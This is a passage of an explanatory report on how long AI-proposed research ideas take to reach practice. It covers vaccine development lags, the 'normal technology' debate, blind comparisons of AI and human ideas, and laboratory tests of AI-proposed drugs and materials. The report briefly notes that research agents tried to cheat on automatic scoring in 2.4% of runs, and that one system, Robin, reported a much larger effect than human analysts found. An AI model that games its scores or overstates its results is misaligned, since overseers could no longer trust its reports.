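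### Why COVID-19 vaccines were so fast

In June 2020, the research group behind the England example asked in *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* (Hanney, Wooding and colleagues, 2020) whether the proverbial 17 years from research to practice could become 17 months for a COVID-19 vaccine. It took less than 11 months from January 11, 2020, when a Chinese team published the genetic sequence of the virus, to December 2, when Britain authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use.

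Much of the research behind the Covid-19 vaccines existed before the pandemic. The Jenner Institute at Oxford and the American company Inovio had been working on vaccines against MERS, a disease caused by a related virus. Other teams had platforms, which are delivery systems they could adapt to a new virus by changing the genetic instructions inside. CEPI, an international fund founded in 2017, had paid for work on an unknown future "Disease X". Moderna, which had such a platform, began testing its vaccine in people about two months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. The lag easily meets a five-year deadline for new ideas if it is counted from the vaccine's design, but it is many years longer if counted from the start of the research behind the platforms.

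Companies usually wait for the results of one trial before paying for the next, because around 90% or more of vaccine candidates fail. In 2020 governments and charities removed this delay by taking on much of the financial risk, and Moderna planned to start production before its trials had finished. The stages also overlapped. Inovio continued its animal studies during Phase 1, and the Jenner Institute planned a combined Phase 2 and Phase 3 trial. Regulators advised the teams throughout instead of waiting for a complete application.

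High infection rates during the pandemic shortened the final trials of Covid-19 vaccines. A vaccine trial compares how many people fall ill with and without the vaccine, so it can't finish until enough people have fallen ill. Suppose a trial needs 160 cases among 20,000 unvaccinated volunteers. That would take less than three months if one in a hundred caught the disease every three months, but eight years if only one in a thousand caught it each year. Pfizer and BioNTech's main trial, with about 43,000 participants, reached its final count of 170 cases less than four months after it began.

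Emergency authorization then let people receive the vaccine before full approval. Regulators had accepted a similar trade-off for HIV drugs, letting companies apply for approval without completing large trials, because the disease was so deadly and patients demanded it. Few other diseases put the same pressure on regulators.

Hanney and colleagues think that better research procedures could outlast the pandemic, and they see promise in platforms for other diseases. Overlapping trials could also be repeated if someone will pay for the failures. COVID-19 research took priority over everything else for funding, ethics reviews and regulators' time, and this displaced less other research than it normally would because lockdowns had already stopped so much of it. A government could give the same priority to one urgent AI-originated drug, but not to a thousand at once. COVID-19 was also widespread,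 which can't be reproduced for other diseases, although researchers can run trials where a disease is already common.

### The argument that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this history to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, sets out its four steps: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people choose to use them, and organizations, laws and customs change to make the most of them. Better AI directly speeds up the first two steps. The last two depend on how quickly people change their behavior, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the full effects to take decades.

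They have kept to this view as AI has improved. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, called advanced AI transformative but still expected its effects to be limited more by human and organizational change than by AI's abilities. They announced a research organization to study the bottlenecks. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework holds unless there is a sharp break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Even then, Narayanan doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

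AI may spread faster than earlier technologies, partly because adoption lags have been shrinking for two centuries. AI is also mostly software, so people can use it on computers and phones they already own, whereas a factory owner had to buy motors and eventually a new building. This is a good reason to expect a fast start, but factories also started with a cheap step, attaching motors to old shafts. In the survey that Gamble describes, researchers were already saving time with AI, but many reported a growing backlog of untested ideas, which suggests a similar pattern today. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the historian Lee Vinsel (2026) considers the way people are taking up generative AI so normal that it's boring.

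The most serious challenge is that AI may help carry out its own proposals. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, has yet to hear a reason why AI couldn't do any particular task a person can, including managing other AIs, and expects robotics to extend this to physical work. Such an AI might have removed one cause of delay in electrification by designing the new factories and training the engineers. But it wouldn't have made scrapping a working steam engine profitable, and it would still have needed the town council's permission. New companies could avoid some of these delays because they have no old equipment to scrap and can organize their work around AI from the start.

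*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, agrees with them that institutions slow diffusion, especially where safety is critical, but argues that they understate AI's impact. The agreement about slow diffusion matters more for a deadline at the end of 2031. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow diffusion is strongest for ideas that require an institution to reorganize, and much weaker for a faster algorithm that one engineer can install.

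### Applying old lags to ideas from machines

Most of the long lags were measured for whole technologies, whereas many of AI's ideas are improvements to something people already use. Comin and Hobijn distinguish between the first tractor and a new version of the tractor, but they had data only for whole technologies. An average across countries is also a poor guide to first use, and an idea is put into practice as soon as somebody starts using it. American merchants were using steamships almost a century and a half before Nigeria adopted them. Forty-five years is therefore a poor starting estimate for an improved drug or program, though it may be reasonable for an idea that requires new factories everywhere.

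Records of how long past technologies took to spread can make success look too likely. Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. An invention that nobody took up has no adoption lag, so the average leaves it out. Historical lags can suggest how long a successful idea might take to spread, but not how likely an AI system's proposal is to succeed.

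David also warned against predicting the computer's future from the dynamo's past, even though measures of their spread grew at similar rates. The share of factory power from motors that drove individual machines or groups of them grew by 26.2% a year between 1899 and 1914. Computers' share of the services that American businesses got from their equipment grew by 26.4% a year between 1979 and 1997. David thought that such matches were usually coincidences and that the computer's path depended on choices people had yet to make.

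Past delays also include both time that AI could save, such as paperwork, and time that it couldn't, such as waiting for patients to recover, and few studies separate the two. AI could even make some waits longer. Hanney and colleagues note that so many medical projects need decisions on funding and ethics that they already have to wait for them. If AI helps scientists submit ten times as many proposals to a committee that still meets once a month, each proposal could wait longer.

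## Experiments that compare AI and human ideas before and after testing

Histories of past technologies mostly cover ideas that worked. To find out how often AI's ideas work, researchers have to test them alongside human ideas under the same conditions. A team at Stanford University did this in two linked studies of natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text and speech. Experts first rated the written ideas, and the team then paid other researchers to carry some of them out.

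### Ratings on paper

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited 49 researchers to write one idea each and 79 to review ideas, and 24 people did both. Every idea was about prompting (ways of instructing a language model) and fell under one of seven topics, such as math, coding or social bias. The writers had ten days and spent an average of 5.5 hours on their ideas.

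The AI ideas came from a program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024. For each topic, the program looked up related papers, wrote 4,000 rough ideas, removed near-duplicates, which left about 200, and ranked those by comparing them in pairs. A language model then rewrote the human and AI proposals in a uniform style to hide clues to their source. In a small check, experts who tried to tell them apart were right half the time, no better than guessing.

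The reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. Si and colleagues found that this difference was statistically significant whether they counted each review separately, averaged the reviews of each idea, or compared the scores that each reviewer gave to the two kinds. They found no significant difference in feasibility, where the AI ideas scored slightly lower, or in expected effectiveness. The overall scores were also close, at 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ideas.

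The comparison was somewhat unfair to the human writers, because 37 of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers placed their submissions at about the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers agreed with one another only 56% of the time about which ideas were among the best and worst, when chance would give 50%. Their overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting they found an idea (0.85, where 1 is a perfect match) but very weakly with how feasible they thought it was (0.10).

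### Results after 100 hours of work

In the follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from a topic the researcher had chosen. AI had produced 24 of the ideas and people the other 19, but the researchers didn't know which kind they had. Each had three months to write the code, run the experiments and describe the results in a four-page paper, and they spent an average of 103 hours. They could change experimental details, such as the dataset, but not the method. In a new round of blind review, 58 experts then wrote 181 reviews. The machine-learning conference ICLR published the paper in 2026.

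| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Extra fall for AI ideas | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 1.04 | 0.025 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 1.84 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 1.83 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 1.35 | 0.004 |

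The AI ideas lost their lead after testing. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the scores for both kinds of idea really fell by the same amount. All four p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05, even after a correction for testing several scores at once.

It's less clear that the AI ideas ended up worse than the human ones. If each of the 181 reviews counts as separate evidence, the human ideas' final scores are significantly higher on every measure except novelty. But four or five reviewers read each project, and reviews of the same project aren't independent. When Si and colleagues counted each project once, none of the final differences was significant.

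Chance may explain part of the fall. The 24 AI ideas in the follow-up had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the earlier study. The 19 human ideas had scored a little below the human average. If both differences were due to luck with reviewers, they would account for roughly 0.8 of the 1.83 points by which the AI ideas' scores fell further than the human ideas' scores, leaving a gap of about one point.

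The reviewers' comments suggest why the AI ideas' scores fell so far. When reviewing proposals, they often assumed that a method would work and asked how exciting it would be if it did. Once results were available, one reviewer wrote that an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" did "not show marked improvements over a basic empathy prompting approach". Others noticed weak comparisons with earlier methods, unsuitable measures of success or high computing costs, which reviewers of the proposals had mostly overlooked.

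The AI was also worse at planning work that fit into three months. Six of its ideas called for people to evaluate the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Reviewers had praised one plan to have native speakers judge a model's answers, and a later reviewer criticized the project for leaving them out. None of the human ideas needed this change. When Si and colleagues excluded those six projects, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

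The experiment is strong evidence that ratings on paper overstated the value of these AI ideas, because the same ideas were rated before and after testing and people were randomly assigned to them. Ratings on paper were a poor guide to human ideas too, since the scores before and after testing were only weakly correlated in most cases. The result may not apply to other fields or to current models, which are far more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The projects were also small. Prompting methods need little equipment, and a long research program might give people more time to fix an idea's weaknesses.

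### Newer models and automated tests

Studies from 2026 use newer models but also change the comparison. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced the human researchers with a program that turned ideas into code and ran it. The models could then use the results to propose better ideas, over ten rounds of 50 or 80 ideas.

One task was to improve a small model's mathematical reasoning. The starting method got 48.0% of the answers right, and the best AI method got 69.4%, slightly ahead of the best student's method in a Stanford graduate course, which got 68.8%. The other task was to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. AI cut the time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human entry on a public leaderboard took 2.1 minutes. Of the three models in the search, only Claude Opus 4.5 clearly kept improving with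 more rounds.

By August 2026, a newer model's ideas were beating human ones in another area of AI research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would make small models less likely to deceive users, invent facts or misbehave in other ways. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each test took about half an hour of training, followed by automatic scoring. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven problems the researchers tackled, the agents found a method that beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours.

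The agents had a large advantage, however, because they could learn from every result, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after submitting them. The AI figure is also inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the top score in a large set of noisy tests is partly luck. A method scored zero unless it improved every one of several measures, so a promising human idea with one fixable flaw could score nothing. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat the result as a direct comparison. Two of the three are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes the model.

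In the same study, 30 runs that began from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests that for problems with a clear score, the quality of the first idea matters less than the number of times the agent can test and revise it. The agents also tried to cheat in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, so even automatic tests need supervision.

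*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human ideas without running experiments, and its results were less favorable to AI. The researchers gave six language models the research literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with papers that people published in 2026. The proposals often addressed the same problems as the human papers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. On one measure, they overlapped with the human papers only 18% as much as the human papers overlapped with one another.

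An idea that nobody else has had may still be good, so Zhong and colleagues also asked experts to review AI proposals and 2026 papers without knowing which was which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and lagged furthest behind in expected success. Those that resembled no human paper were rated lowest. In the 2024 study, however, experts had rated AI ideas at least as likely to work as human ones. The human ideas in the newer study came from published papers, and researchers tend not to publish ideas that fail. The models also included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

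None of these 2026 studies had people carry out AI and human ideas without knowing which were which, so they don't show whether the fall after testing has shrunk. But they suggest that the fall matters much less when a computer can test an idea in half an hour, because the agent can discard a failed idea and try again the same day.

### What AI proposes and what it rejects

When tests are slow, scientists have to choose which ideas to test. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, examined how well AI can help with that choice. They took the research questions from 121,640 preprints (papers released before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They had 26 language models propose hypotheses for these questions, then asked the preprints' authors to rate five hypotheses each. 5,259 scientists supplied 25,139 usable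 sets of ratings.

The models seldom proposed a null hypothesis, which predicts that something has no effect. Human authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed one, no model did. Bao and colleagues suspect this is partly because the models learn from scientific literature, and journals publish few negative findings. Proposing so few null hypotheses could slow progress, because a well-chosen test of whether an effect exists can stop a field from spending years studying one that doesn't.

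The three AI models that rated the hypotheses were also more lenient than the scientists. Almost all their scores fell in the upper middle of the nine-point scale, whereas the scientists gave weak ideas low scores. The correlation between the models' ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35. Telling the models to use extreme scores barely helped. The models also favored AI hypotheses. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave these an average of 6.67 for novelty, compared with 4.36 for the authors' own. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may be stricter.

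Bao and colleagues had more success when they trained a small model on the scientists' ratings. In 69% of pairs of biology hypotheses, the model picked the one that a scientist had rated as more novel. For comparison, independent reviewers of conference papers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time. A better automatic filter therefore looks achievable. But the model learned to predict expert opinion, and the Stanford follow-up showed that experts' opinions of ideas before testing can be poor predictors of the results.

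The scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own work, and they cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new. Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses even when they rated them just as highly. Everyone knew that the hypotheses came from AI, which may explain some of this reluctance. Reluctance among scientists with laboratories could therefore delay tests of good AI ideas.

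People and models also tend to have different kinds of ideas. For *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) collected the central ideas of 11,683 published papers and identified a few earlier studies that had probably inspired each one. They gave nine models summaries of those studies and asked for a new idea.

| Type of idea | Share of human ideas | Share of AI ideas, by model |
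|---|---|---|
| Motivated by a need to connect separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Method mainly combines or unifies existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |

Human researchers set out more often than the models to explain something, measure it or find where a method fails. The task may have encouraged the models to make connections, since they saw only a handful of abstracts, while the researchers knew their field and had probably run experiments. The AI ideas weren't necessarily vague. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.60 out of 3 on an automatic rating of how precisely each idea identified an obstacle, about the same as the human papers' 2.56.

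*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) also reports that 219,655 AI ideas from 12 scientific fields were more alike than human papers from the same areas and covered fewer of the topics that researchers turned to the following year. But Bao and colleagues found that hypotheses from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were as varied as those of human authors. Better models and prompts may therefore be able to solve the problem of repetition.

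### How weak filtering delays good ideas

Weak filtering can delay the test of a good idea because bad ones are tested first. Suppose a laboratory has 21 ideas, only one of which works, and can test one at a time, with each test taking six months. If it tests them in random order, the good idea will on average be the eleventh, and its test will finish after five and a half years. A filter that rejects 15 of the 20 bad ideas and keeps the good one cuts the average to 21 months. A filter that approves nearly everything barely shortens the wait.

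If each test took half an hour, the same laboratory could test all 21 ideas in less than 11 hours, and filtering would hardly matter. Where tests are slow, AI can lengthen the queue by adding ideas faster than it improves the filter, and a filter that is too strict may reject the one idea that works.

In fields where testing is slow, the Stanford results suggest that a short preliminary experiment may screen ideas better than another reviewer's opinion. Reviewers in the 2024 study spent about half an hour on each proposal and missed problems that became obvious after 100 hours of work. A ten-hour trial might have exposed some of them, although it could also have led researchers to reject methods that needed more time to get right.

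### arXiv's limit on new papers

arXiv, where researchers post preprints, is already struggling to keep up with the number of papers. On October 1, 2026, it limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Monthly submissions roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 papers also led to almost 9,000 support requests for the staff and volunteer moderators.

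AI appears to be responsible for much of the recent growth in arXiv submissions. 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that submissions in arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while other categories roughly doubled. Moderators have seen more papers with little content and more "salami" papers, in which authors split one piece of research into several papers. Many authors use AI only to write faster, so the totals don't show how many papers contain ideas that came from AI.

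The limit of two submissions a month saves moderators' time but doesn't separate good papers from bad. Rejected papers count toward it, and a researcher with three excellent results must wait until the next month to post the third. That delay is very short compared with a clinical trial. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that large collaborations can avoid it entirely, because the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper.

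Submissions rose again in October, the first month under the limit, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October has one more day than September, and the daily average rose by only about 1%. The limit may have slowed the growth, but one month is too short to tell.

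## Laboratory tests of hypotheses, proteins and materials proposed by AI

In biology and materials science, an idea's first real test usually happens in a laboratory. Scientists have tested drugs, proteins, crystals and biological explanations that AI proposed. Some of these tests took hours and others weeks, and most show only whether an idea is worth a longer and more expensive test.

### An old cancer drug for liver scarring

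Liver fibrosis is a buildup of scar tissue that can lead to cirrhosis. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, asked Google's Co-Scientist how epigenetic changes, which alter gene activity without changing the DNA sequence, might contribute to fibrosis. Co-Scientist is a group of agents, built on Google's Gemini models, that propose hypotheses, criticize them and rank them in a tournament. It suggested blocking three types of protein: HDACs, BRD4 and DNMT1. Peltz chose two other targets, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4, from the literature.

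*AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes how Peltz's team tested drugs against all five targets. They grew organoids, tiny clusters of human cells that resemble liver tissue, from stem cells engineered to glow when they made collagen, the main material of scars. On day 13 they added a drug and a protein that causes scarring, and they measured the glow from day 17 onward. Drugs that block HDACs or BRD4 prevented scarring without poisoning the cells. The DNMT1 drug didn't work and was toxic. Neither of Peltz's choices worked, although drugs against one of them, EZH2, had reduced liver fibrosis in two mouse models.

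The comparison with Peltz involved only five targets. If two of them were going to work and the five had been divided between Peltz and the AI at random, both would have been among the AI's three 30% of the time.

The most promising drug was vorinostat, an HDAC blocker that the FDA has approved for cancer. Guan and colleagues write that nobody had considered it as a treatment for liver fibrosis, but they also cite earlier experiments in which it reduced fibrosis in rodents. Co-Scientist seems to have found a neglected lead, which is useful but less surprising than a new idea. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) reports that vorinostat blocked 91% of a damage response that can drive scarring, measured as changes in how cells package their DNA rather than as the amount of scar tissue.

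The team added each drug at the same time as the scarring protein, so the experiment shows that vorinostat can prevent scars from forming, but not that it can remove existing ones. The organoids also lack immune cells, which play an important part in many liver diseases. Many drugs that looked promising at this stage have failed in human trials.

Each round took about three weeks, mainly because the cells needed that long to develop. The team had results for 14 drugs when it posted a first version of the paper in May 2025, and for 25 by September. The next steps were more organoid work and talks with drug companies, according to PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* (November 2025). If a company starts a trial, it can draw on what doctors already know about vorinostat's safety in cancer patients.

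### Drugs for leukemia

Google also tested Co-Scientist on acute myeloid leukemia, an aggressive blood cancer. The system searched a list of 2,300 approved drugs, and oncologists chose five of its top 30 suggestions for laboratory tests. Three of the five reduced the survival of leukemia cells, according to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026).

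One of the three, the melanoma drug binimetinib, worked at very low concentrations in three of four types of leukemia cell. But in an earlier Phase 2 trial, it had done little for leukemia patients who had already had many treatments. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. In a later analysis, however, the system recommended it for frail patients who had already had many treatments, similar to those in the Phase 2 trial. Another of the three, cerivastatin, also looked better in cell tests than in patients. It is a cholesterol drug that its maker withdrew in 2001 after patients died of muscle damage.

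In a second round, the researchers asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukemia. Experts picked three, and one, KIRA6, had a clear effect. The table shows the concentration of KIRA6 that cut each cell type's growth by half, so a lower number means the cells are more sensitive.

| Cell type | Concentration (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukemia) | 144 |
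| TK6 (not leukemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasize the 18-fold gap in sensitivity to KIRA6 between KG-1a and the comparison cells. But the comparison cells are more sensitive than HL-60 and MOLM-13, so a dose high enough to stop those cancer cells would harm the comparison cells more. The drug might therefore help only some patients. KIRA6 is also a research compound that no regulator has approved, so it would need the full series of human trials.

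The success rate fell from three in five to one in three when the suggestions had to be new. With only eight drugs, the drop could easily be chance, but it's what one would expect if earlier evidence already supported some of the first five.

Google Research described leukemia experiments when it launched Co-Scientist in February 2025. The full paper came out in *Nature* 15 months later, in May 2026, and all its leukemia results still come from cells. Gottweis and colleagues call these tests a viability check. They expect the move to patients to be "highly challenging" because the body may absorb a drug poorly and a tumor's surroundings can make the tumor resistant to treatment.

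### Robin and macular degeneration

FutureHouse, a San Francisco research organization, built a system called Robin that proposes experiments and analyzes the results. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers, listed ten possible causes of the disease and focused on cells at the back of the eye that normally clear debris. It then reviewed about 400 more papers and suggested 30 existing drugs that might make these cells clear debris faster.

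People carried out the experiments, treating eye cells with a drug for an hour, adding tiny beads that glow once a cell has swallowed them, and waiting three more hours. The team used beads because they were available, although Robin had suggested fragments of the eye's light-sensing cells. One of the first five treatments worked well. It was Y-27632, a laboratory chemical that blocks an enzyme called ROCK. Robin used the results to propose more drugs, and the team tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

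Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased the cells' uptake of beads 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found only a 1.75-fold increase. The result can depend on which cells analysts decide to count. Both analyses found an improvement, but a company choosing a drug for a trial would want to know which estimate to trust. An AI system that tests its own ideas can mislead people if it exaggerates the results.

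Robin's idea also built on earlier research. One of the papers it found had shown that Y-27632 could help eye cells from human donors clear debris, and scientists had already suggested ROCK blockers for the wet form of macular degeneration. Ghareeb and colleagues say that nobody had proposed ripasudil for the dry form, and that it needs tests at other doses and over longer periods. Even then, getting cells in a dish to swallow beads would not show that the drug preserves sight, which could take years to measure because the disease progresses slowly.

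Robin's supervisors later built a system called Kosmos at a new company, Edison Scientific. *Kosmos* (2025) highlights seven of the system's discoveries, in fields from neuroscience to materials science. Four were new, and the other three reproduced findings from preprints or unpublished manuscripts that the system hadn't accessed.

### Matching unpublished discoveries

When an AI system reproduces an unpublished finding, researchers can quickly check its reasoning because somebody has already done the experiments. The best-known example involves short stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which spread between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. A cf-PICI makes its own protein shell, but it needs a tail from a virus to inject its DNA into a new bacterium. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London spent about a decade working out how the same cf-PICIs could turn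 up in so many species. They found that cf-PICIs can use tails from many different viruses, which lets them enter many different hosts.

In 2024, Penadés's team gave Co-Scientist a research question they had already answered but not yet published. Two days later it returned five hypotheses, and the one it ranked first matched the team's answer. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, which it did not. The team had held the result back because of a pending patent, according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025).

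Co-Scientist started much closer to the answer than the researchers had in 2015. According to a New Scientist report quoted in the comments on Slashdot's *Google's AI 'Co-Scientist' Solved a 10-Year Superbug Problem in Two Days* (2025), they gave it their own 2023 paper, which described how these elements steal virus tails. The system still had to infer that the tails could explain the spread between species, which had taken the researchers years.

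Headlines that set Co-Scientist's two days against the team's ten years also compare different things. The ten years included the experiments that proved the answer, and Co-Scientist did none of those. Penadés believes that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved his team years, which is plausible because they could have skipped many wrong turns. They would still have had to test it, along with the other four. Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, report that some of those other hypotheses led to new lines of research in their laboratories. The match put no new idea into practice, because people already had the answer.

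A dispute over unpublished work arose in September 2026 after Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running on its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't accuse anyone of deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't see them.

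The dispute concerns who deserves credit and how independent the agents were, but has little bearing on when anyone might use the enzymes. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Biologists could develop this system much faster than they did CRISPR because they now know what to look for, but they first have to find out whether it does anything useful.

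### Protein designs

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins through reasoning and code, a job that scientists usually give to specialized biology models. The proteins were meant to bind to a chosen target, as many drugs do. About 11% of the designs did so, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). OpenAI's own account, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), reports evidence of binding on all five targets and says that specialized models helped supply sequences and select candidates.

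An 11% success rate is good enough if a laboratory can test many designs at once. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, a batch of 20 has a 90% chance of containing at least one that binds. The real odds probably vary a lot between targets. Besides binding, a drug has to reach the right part of the body, change what its target does and avoid harming anything else. These results were less than two weeks old in early December, so there had been little time for follow-up.

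### Crystals and catalysts

The most disputed laboratory results come from materials science. In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that GNoME, a program that predicts crystal structures, had found 2.2 million new ones, about 380,000 of which looked stable. A stable crystal shouldn't break down into other compounds, which makes it a candidate for synthesis, but its stability gives little information about how to make it or whether it would be useful.

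*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Software suggested recipes based on earlier papers. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in furnaces and examined the products with X-rays. If a sample contained too little of the target, the software changed the recipe and the robots tried again.

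Chemists soon questioned whether A-Lab had made anything new. Robert Palgrave of University College London concluded in 2024 that none of the materials was new (Griffin 2025, *Google's latest AI upgrade gives scientists superpowers*). Palgrave and colleagues at Princeton found errors in the automatic reading of the X-ray data. They also argued that the predictions were based on ordered arrangements of atoms. In many real crystals, two elements share the same positions at random, so an ordered compound that seems new may be a known, disordered one. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, conceded that a person could analyze the samples better but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

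The reply is fair about the robots, which mixed, heated and measured hundreds of samples with little help. But if the software can't reliably identify what the robots made, a faster laboratory will also produce wrong answers faster. Robin's 7.5-fold result points to the same weakness in biology. In both cases the experiment was quick, but the analysis needed a person.

The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri raised a separate objection to GNoME. In 2024 they examined a sample of its predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Google DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed out that other scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted crystals. That is good evidence that the predictions can be accurate, but not that GNoME led anyone to a new material, because those scientists weren't following its suggestions.

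Geoffrey von Maltzahn, chief executive of the American startup Lila Sciences, told Brodsky in *The scientific sprint* that the company's automated laboratories had taken four months to find new catalysts, free of platinum and related metals, for making hydrogen from water. Experts had estimated that conventional methods would take ten years. This is the company's own account of a demonstration, and nobody tested the estimate by doing the work conventionally. Lila plans to leave commercial development to partners, who would need a catalyst that lasts for years in a working plant and is cheap to make in bulk.

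It's hard to name an AI-proposed material that is in commercial use in late 2026. Almost three years after GNoME, Google DeepMind's essay on agents still described AI's top candidates as leads. There may be cases that aren't public, since manufacturers often keep their formulas secret. A new coating or adhesive made mostly from familiar ingredients could reach customers much sooner than a new crystal for batteries, because a factory might only need to change its recipe.

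### What an automated laboratory can speed up

Automated laboratories are older than today's language models. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, describe Adam, a system that formed hypotheses from a computer model of yeast, designed experiments, ran them with robots, interpreted the data and repeated the cycle. It identified twelve genes responsible for particular chemical reactions in yeast. *Representation of research hypotheses* reports that Adam could start about 1,000 experiments and make more than 200,000 observations a day.

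A laboratory like this saves time by working at night and on weekends, running many samples side by side, and beginning the next round as soon as it has analyzed the last one. Automation does not make yeast grow faster or shorten the hours that a powder must spend in a furnace while atoms move between the grains. How much it helps therefore depends on how much of each round is spent waiting for people.

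Suppose a project needs four rounds of tests, each depending on the one before, and people take a week between rounds to study the results and prepare the next experiment. With the liver organoids, each round takes 21 days, so the project lasts 105 days. Removing the three one-week breaks shortens it by 20%, to 84 days. With Robin's four-hour eye-cell test, the same project lasts about 22 days with the breaks and 16 hours without them, if enough cells are ready.

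A new way to measure scarring could also shorten each round of experiments. The organoid experiments produce thousands of images, and AI might find a reliable sign of scarring in them that appears after three days instead of a week or more.

People also still do much of the physical work. Robin produced outlines of experiments, and scientists had to turn them into detailed instructions and carry them out. Clinical Laboratory International notes that the teams behind Robin and Co-Scientist both want closer links to automated laboratories. Yet Google DeepMind, which is investing in such laboratories, says that they suit only some fields, cost a lot to build and are still at an early stage. Its caution, 16 years after the paper on Adam, suggests that building a robot scientist that can handle varied and delicate work is harder than coming up with the idea.

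### Public money for testing

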